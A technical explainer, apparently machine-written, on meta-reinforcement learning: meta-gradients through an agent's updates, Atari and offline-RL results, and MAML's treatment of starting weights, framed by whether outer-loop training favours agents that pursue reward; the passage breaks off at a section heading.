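# Meta-gradients, MAML and learned optimisers: training how an agent learns, and whether this favours agents that pursue reward

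## What does it mean to optimise how an agent learns?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which one training process adjusts how another one works. When applied to agents that act for reward, it is called meta-reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people design a learning algorithm, which produces a way of behaving. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in meta-reinforcement learning, machine learning also produces all or part of the algorithm, and the human work shifts to building the environments in which this can happen.

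The aim is to learn new tasks from less experience. A standard algorithm that starts from nothing may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn to reach a single goal on a flat plane, whereas an agent already trained on many such tasks can find a new goal within a handful of episodes. However, meta-training takes far more data than ordinary training, and the resulting algorithm may do worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Most of the work dates from after 2016.

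### The basic terms, in a small game

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy game called Catch, which is simple enough to introduce the terms. The board is a grid of 6 by 11 cells. A pellet appears at a random place in the top row and falls one cell at each step. The agent controls a paddle in the bottom row, which starts in the centre and can move one cell left or right or stay still. The game ends when the pellet lands, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. No other step gives a reward.

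One such game is an episode. The state is the positions of the pellet and paddle, the actions are the three moves, and the policy is the function that gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities.

The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

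Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a move made four steps before a catch has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With γ = 0, only the last move of the game has a return above zero. The best moves in Catch are the same for any γ above zero, because the pellet always takes the same time to fall. In a racing game, the value of γ can change which moves are best. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a driver who receives a reward of 1 at the finish and 0 everywhere else. A fast race then has a higher return than a slow one only if γ is below one.

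Networks mostly learn by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. The gradient of the loss states, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction, and a number called the learning rate sets how far. Catch poses a difficulty here, since the learner has no formula for the game that it could differentiate from the weights through to the reward. Policy-gradient methods get round this by trial. The agent plays, and the update then raises the probability of actions that led to a higher return and lowers the probability of actions that led to a lower one, which OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching material, presents as the key idea. For weights θ, policy π, learning rate α and an action aₜ taken in state sₜ, the simplest version is

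θ ← θ + α · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The last factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more probable. The return sets the sign and size of the change. If the paddle went left and caught the pellet, going left becomes more probable in that position, and if it missed, going left becomes less probable.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

In an ordinary training run, the discount factor, learning rate, initial weights, form of the loss and update formula are fixed. Meta-learning turns some of these into meta-parameters, which a second process, the outer optimiser, adjusts. The inner learner is the agent whose weights change through ordinary training updates, and the inner objective is the loss or reward that those updates follow. The outer optimiser follows an outer objective, which measures how well the inner learner does after its updates, usually by the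 reward it earns.

In each turn of the outer loop, the outer optimiser holds the meta-parameters η fixed while the inner learner makes M updates, which take its weights from θ₀ to θ′. The updated agent then plays a new episode, and the result gives the outer objective. The outer optimiser changes η in the direction that would have improved that result. M is called the outer horizon, and it is the number of inner updates whose effects count towards each change to η. It can be as small as one or as long as a lifetime, which is the full run of updates from an inner learner's first weights to its last. If every update is differentiable, the outer optimiser can follow the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the outer objective with respect to η, computed by applying the chain rule back through the updates.

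In the experiment on Catch, η was the set of weights of a second network, which took a stretch of play as input and produced a target towards which the update moved the agent. Xu and colleagues gave the inner updates only three steps of play at a time, while the outer objective used the return of the full game. Looking three steps ahead is not enough to play Catch perfectly, yet the trained agent reached an average return of 1, the maximum, over ten independent runs. The learned rule must therefore have brought in information from beyond the three steps, by using the agent's own predictions in place of rewards not yet received. Human designers already knew this technique, called bootstrapping, but here it emerged from optimising only the final score.

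Beck and colleagues write the outer objective as the expected sum of returns over the episodes of a lifetime, averaged over a range of tasks, with the option of leaving out the first K episodes. If K is zero, every pellet counts from the first game. If K is ten, the learner can miss pellets in the first ten games without lowering its score, as long as it plays well afterwards, so the outer optimiser will favour bolder exploration at the start.

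### Credit for later learning

Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes the ordinary policy-gradient loop in three steps: collect an episode with the current policy, estimate the gradient from that episode, and update the weights. The update uses only the sampled play, so a move that the paddle never tried earns no credit of its own, however good it would have been. A move also earns no credit for its effect on later learning. Suppose that early in training the paddle moves to the left edge and misses the pellet, and that this experience makes the next hundred updates more effective. The move's return is −1 (before discounting), so the update makes the move less likely. The better play that follows produces higher returns, but the formula assigns them to the moves made in those later episodes.

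An outer loop can account for effects on later learning, which an ordinary policy gradient leaves out. Many policy-gradient losses include a bonus for keeping the agent's choice of moves varied, and the size of that bonus can be a meta-parameter. With a larger bonus, the agent catches fewer pellets now. But if learners with the larger bonus catch more pellets a thousand updates later, an outer optimiser with a horizon of a thousand updates will tend to raise the bonus.

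In that example, the credit goes to a setting rather than to any single move. This distinction is less clear when the meta-parameters are the agent's starting weights, because those weights also produce its first moves. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot cook that must adapt to a stranger's kitchen. Engineers could train it in one kitchen and fine-tune it in the next, but the first stage would then take no account of the second. If they instead train it across many kitchens and score it after it has adapted, the robot can learn to gather better data as well as to use data better, for instance by attending first to whatever is unusual in the room. The robot cook is still an aspiration, and robots in actual studies mostly learn to handle objects or walk. The same logic still applies, so an outer loop can reward behaviour for what the agent learns from it.

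Writers often call a learner "myopic", which can mean at least three things. Myopia about steps means ignoring rewards that come after the present step, as with a discount factor of zero. The lecture slides *Policy Gradient Algorithms* describe the discount factor as controlling how myopic or farsighted a learner is in this sense, and list 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 among the common choices. Myopia about episodes means ignoring rewards in later episodes, which a plain policy gradient does whatever its discount factor. Myopia about updates means ignoring how the present update will change later ones. An outer loop is meant to correct this third kind of myopia, but it corrects little if its horizon is short. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that methods that learn a general-purpose rule over many lifetimes need several inner updates for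 each outer one, because otherwise the outer update doesn't account for how the rule affects the course of learning.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward, which may not be what a designer would call an episode. If a designer adds up the reward over twenty games of Catch and trains on the total, all twenty games form one episode for credit assignment, so training can reinforce an action that loses reward in the first game but gains more in the last.

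### The main methods

The table below is based on one by Xu and colleagues, which sorts work up to 2020 by a few properties. Methods differ in whether they tune the settings of a known update rule or train a network that is itself the rule. They also differ in whether they adjust the meta-parameters during the agent's only lifetime or need many lifetimes, usually on different tasks. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) and RL² are the two standard starting points. FRODO is the method from the Catch experiment, and LPG, the learned policy gradient, comes from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). IDBD and SMD are older methods from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples instead of reward.

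| What the outer optimiser adjusts | Examples | Lifetimes | Update rule | Gradient through the updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | IDBD, SMD | one | known | yes |
| Discount factor, added rewards, extra training tasks | early meta-gradient agents | one | known | yes |
| Starting weights | MAML | many | known | yes |
| Optimiser | a learned gradient-based optimiser | many | new | yes |
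| Loss function | ML3, MetaGenRL | many | new | yes |
| Loss function | Evolved Policy Gradients | many | new | no |
| Targets for the agent's outputs | LPG | many | new | yes |
| Target for the agent's outputs | FRODO | one | new | yes |
| Weights of a network with memory | RL² | many | new | no |

A method with a "no" in the last column can still count later reward. An outer optimiser can try many slightly different settings of the meta-parameters, run each for a while, and move towards those that earned more. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this technique, called evolution strategies, to maximise the sum of rewards over a whole lifetime. It avoids the memory limits that arise when computing gradients through a long inner loop.

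Unlike the other methods, RL² is a form of memory-based meta-learning, in which ordinary reinforcement learning trains a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) on a broad range of problems. The trained network then adapts to a new problem through its activations alone, and can keep doing so with its weights frozen, as *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. RL² does not reset the memory between the games of a lifetime, and its objective covers the rewards of all of them. A policy gradient can therefore credit a move in the first game for catches in the tenth without differentiating through weight updates. However, what the network has learned is tied to that network. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* criticises both RL² and MAML for not clearly separating the agent from the algorithm, which means the result fits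 only one architecture.

### Earning reward and pursuing it

A perfect Catch player earns as much reward as the game allows, but we can't tell from its score whether it pursues reward or catching pellets, because in Catch a caught pellet and a reward of 1 always occur together. To test this, we can change the game so that a catch gives no reward, and add a switch that gives a reward of 1 but makes the agent miss the pellet. An agent that reliably chooses the reward without the task over the task without the reward is a reward-seeking agent. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so the agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. An agent that keeps catching pellets for no reward is not reward-seeking, however much reward it collected in training. Such an agent is quite conceivable, since a policy gradient strengthens whatever computations led to the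 reward, and those may have concerned pellets.

A reward-sensitive agent changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it observes, whatever its goal. Memory-based agents are usually designed to be reward-sensitive. Their task is partly unknown to them, including what it rewards, so Beck and colleagues include the last reward in what the agent observes at each step. Suppose that in a family of games, half reward catching pellets and half reward dodging them. A well-trained agent that received −1 in its first game would change how it played. It would be using the reward as evidence about which game it is in, which doesn't show whether it would take the switch.

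Work on language models uses "reward-seeking" more broadly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This requires the model to represent its grader internally, which the switch test does not. The definition also covers both models that pursue reward for its own sake and models that pursue it to serve another aim, such as avoiding modification. The switch test is more useful for agents as small as a Catch player because it does not depend on what they believe.

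An outer optimiser selects inner learners by the reward they earn after learning, which can take many updates. Does this favour agents that pursue reward as a goal, or only agents that learn their tasks quickly and treat reward as information about what the task is?

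## How is a gradient taken through an agent's own update?

Whether an outer optimiser favours agents that pursue reward depends partly on the information it uses. Most of the methods listed in the previous section use the meta-gradient. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) derives it for an agent that learns a single task in a single lifetime.

### One update and its score

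The derivation starts from an ordinary training update:

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η).

Here θ and θ′ are the agent's weights before and after the update, η is the meta-parameters, and τ is the sequence of states, actions and rewards that the agent learns from. The function f computes the change in the weights from θ, τ and η. In the simple policy gradient of the previous section, f is α · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ). If η is the discount factor γ, it affects f through the return Gₜ.

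The agent then plays on with its new weights and collects a second stretch of experience, τ′. The outer objective J(τ′, θ′) measures how well it did there. Since η does not appear in J, it can affect the score only by way of θ′, and the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = ∂J/∂θ′ · dθ′/dη.

The first factor is how much the score changes with each updated weight. The second is how much each updated weight changes with η. With n weights and one meta-parameter, each factor is a list of n numbers, and the meta-gradient is found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The outer optimiser then updates η using η ← η + β · dJ/dη, where β is the outer learning rate.

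In Catch, a move made four steps before a catch has a return of γ⁴. The derivative of this with respect to γ is 4γ³, or about 2.9 when γ is 0.9. A γ of 0.91 would therefore have raised the return by about 0.03 and made the update about 4.5% larger. Whether a larger update would have helped depends on the second stretch of play. For one move a in the first stretch and one move a′ in the second, with return G′, the meta-gradient is

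dJ/dγ = α · (∂Gₜ/∂γ) · G′ · [∇ log π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a′ | s′)].

The bracket is the dot product of two directions in weight space. It is positive if making the first move more probable also makes the second more probable. So if the second move led to a catch, γ goes up when a stronger push towards the first move would have made the second more likely, and goes down when it would have made the second less likely.

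The second stretch of experience has to be new. If the outer objective scored an update on the same experience that produced it, an update that only fitted chance events in that experience would look good. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver took this safeguard, called online cross-validation, from Richard Sutton's 1992 work on tuning learning rates. It needs no extra experience, because each stretch can be used once for training and once for testing.

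### Why the outer objective has its own discount

The outer objective also contains a return, so it needs a discount factor too. Xu and colleagues fix it in advance. If it were the same γ that the outer optimiser adjusts, the score could rise without any improvement in play. A catch four steps away counts for 0.66 when γ is 0.9 and for 0.96 when γ is 0.99, even if the paddle moves identically. For an agent that mostly misses, the outer optimiser could raise the score by lowering γ towards zero, since this would remove most of the penalty for a miss from the sum. With a fixed outer discount, changing γ raises the score only if it leads to weights that make the agent play better.

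The outer discount is meant to represent what the designer wants, and someone still has to choose it. It could be much more farsighted than the inner discount, and Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that it might even span many episodes. The outer objective would then count reward from later episodes, although each inner update might still ignore it.

### Effects that build up over several updates

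So far η has acted on one update only. In a longer run, the weights before the latest update already depend on η through all the earlier ones. Call this accumulated dependence z, so that z = dθ/dη. Differentiating the update rule gives the value of z after the next update:

z′ = (I + ∂f/∂θ) z + ∂f/∂η.

The last term is the direct effect of η on the new update. The first term carries forward the earlier effects of η. In that term, the identity matrix I preserves the existing difference in the weights, and ∂f/∂θ adds the change in the update that this difference causes. The quantity z is called a trace because it accumulates the effects of η on the weights over successive updates.

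The difficulty is the size of ∂f/∂θ, which has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights gives it a trillion entries. Xu and colleagues list substitutes that take less computation. One keeps only the diagonal of the matrix. Another multiplies the first term by a decay rate μ between 0 and 1, so that the effects of older updates fade. Some fading is reasonable because the formula assumes a constant η, whereas η changes throughout training. Setting μ to zero takes the least computation, because it drops the first term. The outer horizon is then a single update, which makes the outer optimiser myopic about updates, with biases that depend on how slowly the effects of η appear.

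### A worked example with one weight

The calculation is short enough to write out in full if the learner has only one weight. This example has no game or reward, so the outer optimiser lowers a loss instead of raising a score. The inner loss is ½(θ − η)², so training pulls the weight θ towards η. The outer loss is ½(θ′ − 1)², because the designer wants the updated weight θ′ to be 1. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1.

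The gradient of the inner loss is θ − η, and one update gives

θ′ = θ − 0.1(θ − η) = 0.9θ + 0.1η.

Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the target. Starting from 0, the weight is 0.1η after one update, 0.19η after two and 0.271η after three. After K updates it is

θ = η(1 − 0.9ᴷ).

The trace gives the same numbers. In this example ∂f/∂θ is −0.1 and ∂f/∂η is 0.1, so z′ = 0.9z + 0.1, and z goes through 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 on its way to 1. The meta-gradient is the slope of the outer loss at the final weight, multiplied by the trace:

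(θ − 1)(1 − 0.9ᴷ).

It reaches zero when the final weight is exactly 1, which requires η = 1/(1 − 0.9ᴷ).

| Updates K | Final weight | Best target η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100η | 10 |
| 5 | 0.410η | 2.44 |
| 10 | 0.651η | 1.54 |
| 50 | 0.995η | 1.005 |

The designer wants a weight of 1, but the best target for a learner with a single update is 10, because one update covers only a tenth of the distance to the target. The best inner objective therefore differs from the outer objective when the learner gets few updates, and the two converge as it gets more. The reward a designer cares about can similarly differ from the best reward to train on.

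A target that suits a short run can be very bad for a long one. If the learner trains for 50 updates on the target of 10, its weight ends at 9.95 and the outer loss is about 40, compared with 0.5 before training. The best target also depends on the learner's current weight. For one more update, the best target is 10 if the weight is 0, 5.5 if it is 0.5, and 1 if it is 1. A method that adjusts η during a single lifetime therefore has to keep adjusting it.

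### Forward and backward differentiation

There are two ways to organise the calculation, and both give the same answer. With η = 1, three updates move the weight to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, which is 0.729 short of the designer's goal.

Forward differentiation computes the trace step by step during training. After the third update the trace is 0.271, and multiplying it by the final slope of −0.729 gives a meta-gradient of about −0.198. The negative sign means a higher target would lower the loss.

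Backward differentiation, also called reverse mode, starts after the last update and works back through the earlier ones. The third update contributes 0.1 × −0.729, or −0.0729. A change made at the second update shrinks by a tenth during the third, so the second contributes −0.0656. The first contributes −0.0590, and the three add up to −0.198 again. An outer optimiser with a horizon of one update would have used only the third update's contribution. It would have moved η in the right direction, but with a gradient just over a third of the true size.

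Backward and forward differentiation need very different amounts of time and memory. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) derived and compared both in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*. The time for backward differentiation grows with the number of updates, as it does for training itself, and hardly depends on the number of meta-parameters. Its memory use also grows with the number of updates, because it needs the weights from every step. Forward differentiation can overwrite the old weights as it goes, but its time grows with the number of updates multiplied by the number of meta-parameters. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) gives the memory use of forward differentiation as the number of weights times the number of meta-parameters, however long the run.

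A network of ten million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes. Backward differentiation through 1,000 updates has to store about 40 gigabytes of weights, plus the intermediate results inside the network. Forward differentiation with respect to a single discount factor needs only another 40 megabytes, but if the meta-parameters are themselves a network of ten million weights, the forward trace would take up 400 terabytes. Forward differentiation therefore suits cases with only a few meta-parameters, while learned loss functions and learned optimisers mostly need backward differentiation.

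Franceschi and colleagues used both backward and forward differentiation. In one experiment they took 5,000 training images of handwritten digits and gave half of them wrong labels. Each image had its own meta-parameter, which set how much it counted in training, and the outer objective was the error on a separate set with correct labels. Backward differentiation suited this experiment because there were so many meta-parameters, and the method picked out mislabelled images. For a speech-recognition task they used forward differentiation, which also makes a meta-gradient available at every step, so the outer optimiser can change η during training. The trace of Xu and colleagues is also a form of forward differentiation.

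*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) reduces the memory that backward differentiation needs by running training in reverse. For gradient descent with momentum, a common optimiser, the program can recover the earlier weights from the later ones if it keeps a few extra bits to undo rounding errors.

An update already contains a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which describe how the gradient for one weight changes when another weight moves. These form a table called the Hessian, with a row and a column for each weight. Programs avoid building the table and compute only its product with a list of numbers. Standard implementations use backward differentiation for both the first and second derivatives, so they store the intermediate results of both. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian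 and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hessian's symmetry to compute the same product with forward differentiation on top of backward. The meta-gradient stays exact, and in the paper's tests the method needed less than a tenth of the memory and up to 25% less time. Memory and time still rise in proportion to the number of updates, which the paper gives as a reason why researchers are often limited to small models and short horizons.

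### The Atari experiments of 2018

Xu and colleagues tuned the discount factor γ and the bootstrapping parameter λ, two numbers that define the return. The parameter λ sets how far the agent relies on its own predictions. With λ = 0, the return is one real reward plus the agent's prediction of everything that follows. With λ = 1, it keeps adding up real rewards. Values in between mix the two.

The first tests were small problems in which the agent only had to predict the return. One was a chain of ten steps, where every other step gave a reward of 0.1 and the rest gave random rewards that averaged zero. Each state had its own γ. A good predictor should keep counting later rewards after a step with a fixed reward but cut the sum short at a noisy one. Training with the meta-gradient did produce high values of γ at the fixed-reward steps and low values at the noisy ones.

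The main test used 57 Atari video games, with a separate agent trained for 200 million frames on each. The baseline was IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and one learner updates the weights. IMPALA is an actor-critic method: the network both chooses moves and predicts the return, and the update reinforces moves that turn out better than predicted. The meta-gradient version adjusted a single γ, a single λ or both with every update to the agent. The trace decay was zero, so the outer gradient included the effect of these settings on only one update.

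The table shows the median score over the games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Games began either from a position from human play or after a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing. The discount in each column heading is the fixed outer discount for the agents that tuned γ, and the agent's own discount for the others.

| What the meta-gradient tuned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
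|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (IMPALA) | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

The best of these were record scores at the time. Nearly all of the benefit came from tuning γ, and tuning λ alone made the agent slightly worse from idle starts. The size of the benefit also depends on how well the baseline is set up. From idle starts, tuning γ added 89 points to an agent with the original discount of 0.99, but only 18 to one with a discount of 0.995. Raising the baseline's discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 added more than 65 points in both conditions. The value of 0.995 came from a search over four discounts, in which 0.999 did far worse, with 114.9% from human starts. The meta-gradient did not remove the need for such a search, because the outer discount was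 chosen using the search results.

The agent's predictions also become out of date when γ changes, because they refer to a particular return. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the network the current γ and λ as inputs, so that it could learn predictions for many values at once. Without that input, the agent that tuned γ had a median score of 183% from human starts, below the untuned baseline of 211.9%. The extra calculation slowed the system from about 20,000 game steps a second to about 13,000.

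Later work extended the approach to many other settings. The survey *Meta-Policy Gradients* covers agents that tuned added rewards, extra prediction tasks and the form of the return. It also covers a self-tuning agent from 2020 that adjusted almost all of IMPALA's settings, and whose gains on Atari grew as the meta-gradient tuned more of them.

### A learned coefficient in 2026

*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) applies the same calculation to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot gather more during training. The agent's critic, a network that estimates how good each action is, is unreliable for actions that are rare in the records. An existing method, TD3+BC, therefore trains the policy to favour both actions that the critic rates highly and actions in the records. A coefficient sets the balance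 between the two, and designers normally fix it in advance.

Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization (RAPO) learns the coefficient instead. Every 20 training steps, it makes a trial update to the policy with the current coefficient. It scores the updated policy on a separate batch of records and differentiates that score through the trial update with respect to the coefficient. It then adjusts the coefficient and discards the trial update. The real update still uses the TD3+BC loss, and the outer horizon is one update, as in the Atari experiments.

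TD3+BC uses one policy both to choose the agent's actions and to supply the actions used to calculate the critic's training targets. RAPO also splits this policy into two copies, one for each job, with separate coefficients. The first copy's coefficient changes according to how much the trial update seems to improve the agent's actions, and the second's changes to keep the critic's targets stable.

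Cho and colleagues tested the method on fifteen simulated walking, running and maze-navigation tasks, with four training runs each. The average score rose from 61.2 with TD3+BC to 83.0, and on the maze tasks alone it rose from 31.7 to 70.0. Adding a learned coefficient to IQL, whose critic does not depend on the policy, raised the average from 69.3 to 73.5.

Only part of the larger gain comes from adjusting the coefficients during training. In a control experiment, Cho and colleagues kept both policies but fixed their coefficients from the start at the final values from earlier RAPO runs. These agents averaged 78.4, so continued adjustment accounted for 4.6 of the 22 points. The rest came from splitting the policy and from starting with good coefficients, which RAPO had been needed to find. The headline figures are also somewhat inflated, because Cho and colleagues picked the best of three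 learning rates for the coefficients on each task, using the same four runs that they reported. With a single rate of 0.0003 for all tasks, the maze average was 64.2, still about twice that of TD3+BC.

RAPO's outer objective is an estimate of improvement from the critic, rather than the reward the agent earns, because no new play takes place. Cho and colleagues point out that a better estimate does not guarantee a higher return.

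*Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) uses a meta-gradient to choose what a trading agent should learn to predict alongside its main task. The method can differentiate through several updates. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a meta-gradient to adjust the weight each agent in a team gives to each of several objectives, based on how the team performs afterwards.

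### What the meta-gradient measures

A meta-gradient has one number for each meta-parameter, which estimates how fast the outer score would change if that meta-parameter moved slightly, given the learner's current weights and the experience it collected. In the example with one weight and one update, if η starts at 0, the derivative of the outer loss is −0.1. This gives the direction in which to move η, but not its best value, which is 10. With an outer learning rate of 1, the first step takes η to 0.1, and each later step closes another 1% of the remaining distance, so η approaches 10 without the outer optimiser calculating that value in advance.

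The estimate also omits some of a setting's effects. RAPO treats the critic as fixed while it scores a trial update, so the meta-gradient leaves out how a coefficient will alter the critic later. The trace of Xu and colleagues treats each stretch of past experience as given, although a different γ would have led to a different policy, which would have gathered different experience to learn from. If a setting is useful mainly because it leads the agent to explore, such a trace can miss much of its value.

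Xu and colleagues describe their agent as asking itself "which return results in the best performance?" This is a figure of speech for multiplying two derivatives. The inner learner needs no information about the outer objective for this calculation. The learner with one weight moves towards 10 because that reduces its inner loss, and the designer's goal of 1 is not part of its update. The outer optimiser does not need a model of the learner's goal either.

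Later reward still shapes the agent, because it determines which way η moves and so what the weights become. But it acts through behaviour, since the outer objective scores the moves that the updated agent makes in the second stretch of play. Like any score in Catch, this score is the same for a player that pursues pellets and one that pursues reward if they make the same moves. An outer optimiser could therefore favour the reward-seeking agent only if pursuing reward led to different moves somewhere in training, or made the agent learn faster.

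## What does MAML train an agent's starting weights to do?

MAML trains an agent's starting weights so that the agent learns new tasks quickly. These weights are the meta-parameters, and the outer objective scores the agent after one or a few ordinary updates on a new task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced the method in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. The starting weights also determine the agent's behaviour before its first update, so MAML shows what happens to early behaviour when only later behaviour is scored.

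### The training loop

MAML needs a family of related tasks, each with its own loss Lᵢ. One turn of the outer loop has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. For each task, start from the shared weights θ and take a gradient step on a few examples, which gives the adapted weights θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).
3. Measure each task's loss at its adapted weights, using new examples from the same task.
4. Move θ in the direction that lowers the sum of those losses.

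The program then discards the adapted weights and keeps only the new θ. After meta-training, the agent applies the same kind of update on an unfamiliar task.

Step 4 requires the derivative of Lᵢ(θᵢ′) with respect to θ. By the chain rule, this is the gradient at the adapted weights multiplied by the rate at which the adapted weights change with the start. Differentiating the update in step 2 gives that rate as I − αHᵢ, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the task's loss at θ. The meta-gradient is therefore

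Σᵢ (I − αHᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

The gradient on the right gives the direction that improves the adapted weights, and the factor (I − αHᵢ) converts this into a change to the starting weights. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, the inner update already corrects much of the error there, so changing the starting weights in that direction has little effect on the adapted weights.

First-order versions of MAML leave out αHᵢ to avoid computing second derivatives. They still take the inner step and evaluate the gradient at the adapted weights, but they apply that gradient to the starting weights as if any change to the starting weights changed the adapted weights by the same amount.

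### Two tasks that share one weight

Suppose the learner has a single weight θ and two tasks, with losses ½θ² and ½ · 9(θ − 1)². The best weight is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second. The step size α is 0.1.

Ordinary joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. The gradient of this sum is θ + 9(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.9. This is close to 1 because the same size of error adds nine times as much loss on the steep task as on the other.

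One inner update moves the weight a tenth of the way to 0 on the shallow task and nine tenths of the way to 1 on the steep task. The losses after the update are 0.405θ² on the shallow task and 0.045(θ − 1)² on the steep task, where θ is the starting weight. Starting a given distance from the optimum now adds nine times as much loss on the shallow task as on the steep one, so the best starting weight is 0.1.

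At the adapted weights, the two tasks' gradients are 0.9θ and 0.9(θ − 1). First-order MAML uses these gradients directly, and they cancel at θ = 0.5, halfway between the tasks' optima. Full MAML first multiplies each gradient by its task's value of 1 − αH, which is 0.9 for the first task and 0.1 for the second. This moves the starting weight to 0.1.

| Training method | Starting weight | Total loss before the update | Total loss after one update |
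|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Full MAML | 0.1 | 3.65 | 0.04 |

The MAML start is about eight times worse than the joint start before any learning, but about eight times better after one update. The outer objective measures only the loss after the update, so a bad start on the steep task does not matter as long as one step corrects it.

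MAML also fits the start to a particular update. If someone later trains from 0.1 with a step size of 0.01, the total loss after one step is about 3.0, compared with 0.43 from the joint start.

### Full and first-order MAML in practice

The gap between the full and first-order methods is large here because the two tasks have such different curvatures. Finn and colleagues found almost no gap in image recognition. Each of their tasks had five unfamiliar classes of object, with one or five labelled photographs of each. With one photograph per class, full MAML classified 48.7% of new images correctly and the first-order version 48.1%. With five, both reached about 63%. Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning scored 28.9% with one photograph per class and 49.8% with five. Leaving out the second derivatives made the network computation about a third faster.

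Finn and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from evaluating the gradient after the update. They suggested that the gap was small because networks of the kind they used are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives may mostly be close to zero.

A simpler experiment shows what MAML adds to ordinary pretraining. Each task was to fit a sine wave of random height and offset from a few points. A network pretrained on all the waves adapted badly, because different waves often required different outputs for the same input. The MAML network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it inferred the curve's height and offset in the other half. It also kept improving over further updates, although it had been trained only to perform well after one.

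### When the starting policy collects the data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in image recognition, the starting weights affect the data used for the first update, because the agent collects that data by following its starting policy. Starting weights can therefore be good because they are easy to adapt or because they make the agent behave in ways that produce useful data.

Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, separated these two effects in the meta-gradient. Let τ be an episode played before the update and τ′ one played after it, with returns R(τ) and R(τ′), and let π′ be the updated policy. The part of the meta-gradient that makes the weights easy to adapt is

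(I + αR(τ)∇² log π(τ)) · R(τ′)∇ log π′(τ′).

This is the earlier formula with a plus sign, because the agent now increases a return instead of reducing a loss. It makes successful behaviour after the update more likely but treats the first episodes as fixed. Crediting the agent for collecting useful data in those episodes requires a separate term, which has two versions.

One comes from E-MAML, a variant that *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to encourage exploration. Its term is

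R(τ′) ∇ log π(τ).

This is an ordinary policy gradient for the starting policy, except that it uses the return from after the update. If the agent does well after the update, everything it did in the episodes before the update becomes more likely. When the update uses twenty episodes, all twenty get the same credit, including any from which the agent learned nothing.

The original MAML formulation leads to a more selective term:

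α [R(τ)∇ log π(τ) · R(τ′)∇ log π′(τ′)] ∇ log π(τ).

The bracket is the dot product of the update the first episode causes and the update that would improve later play. It is large when the first episode produces a large update in a helpful direction, so each episode receives credit for its own contribution.

A small example shows how this differs from rewarding early success. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and a single weight sets the odds. In this task, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives −1. Whichever way the agent goes first, the update raises the probability of left by the same amount, because it makes a rewarded move more likely and a penalised move less likely. The bracket therefore has the same value in both cases, and going right gets as much credit as going left. If going right gave a reward of 0 instead, it would cause no update and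 get no credit.

Rothfuss and colleagues treat the two formulations as having the same objective. They are strictly the same only when the agent collects many episodes before it updates. MAML's formula uses the average update, while E-MAML's uses the update from the episodes that the agent happened to collect.

### Why differentiating twice loses the credit

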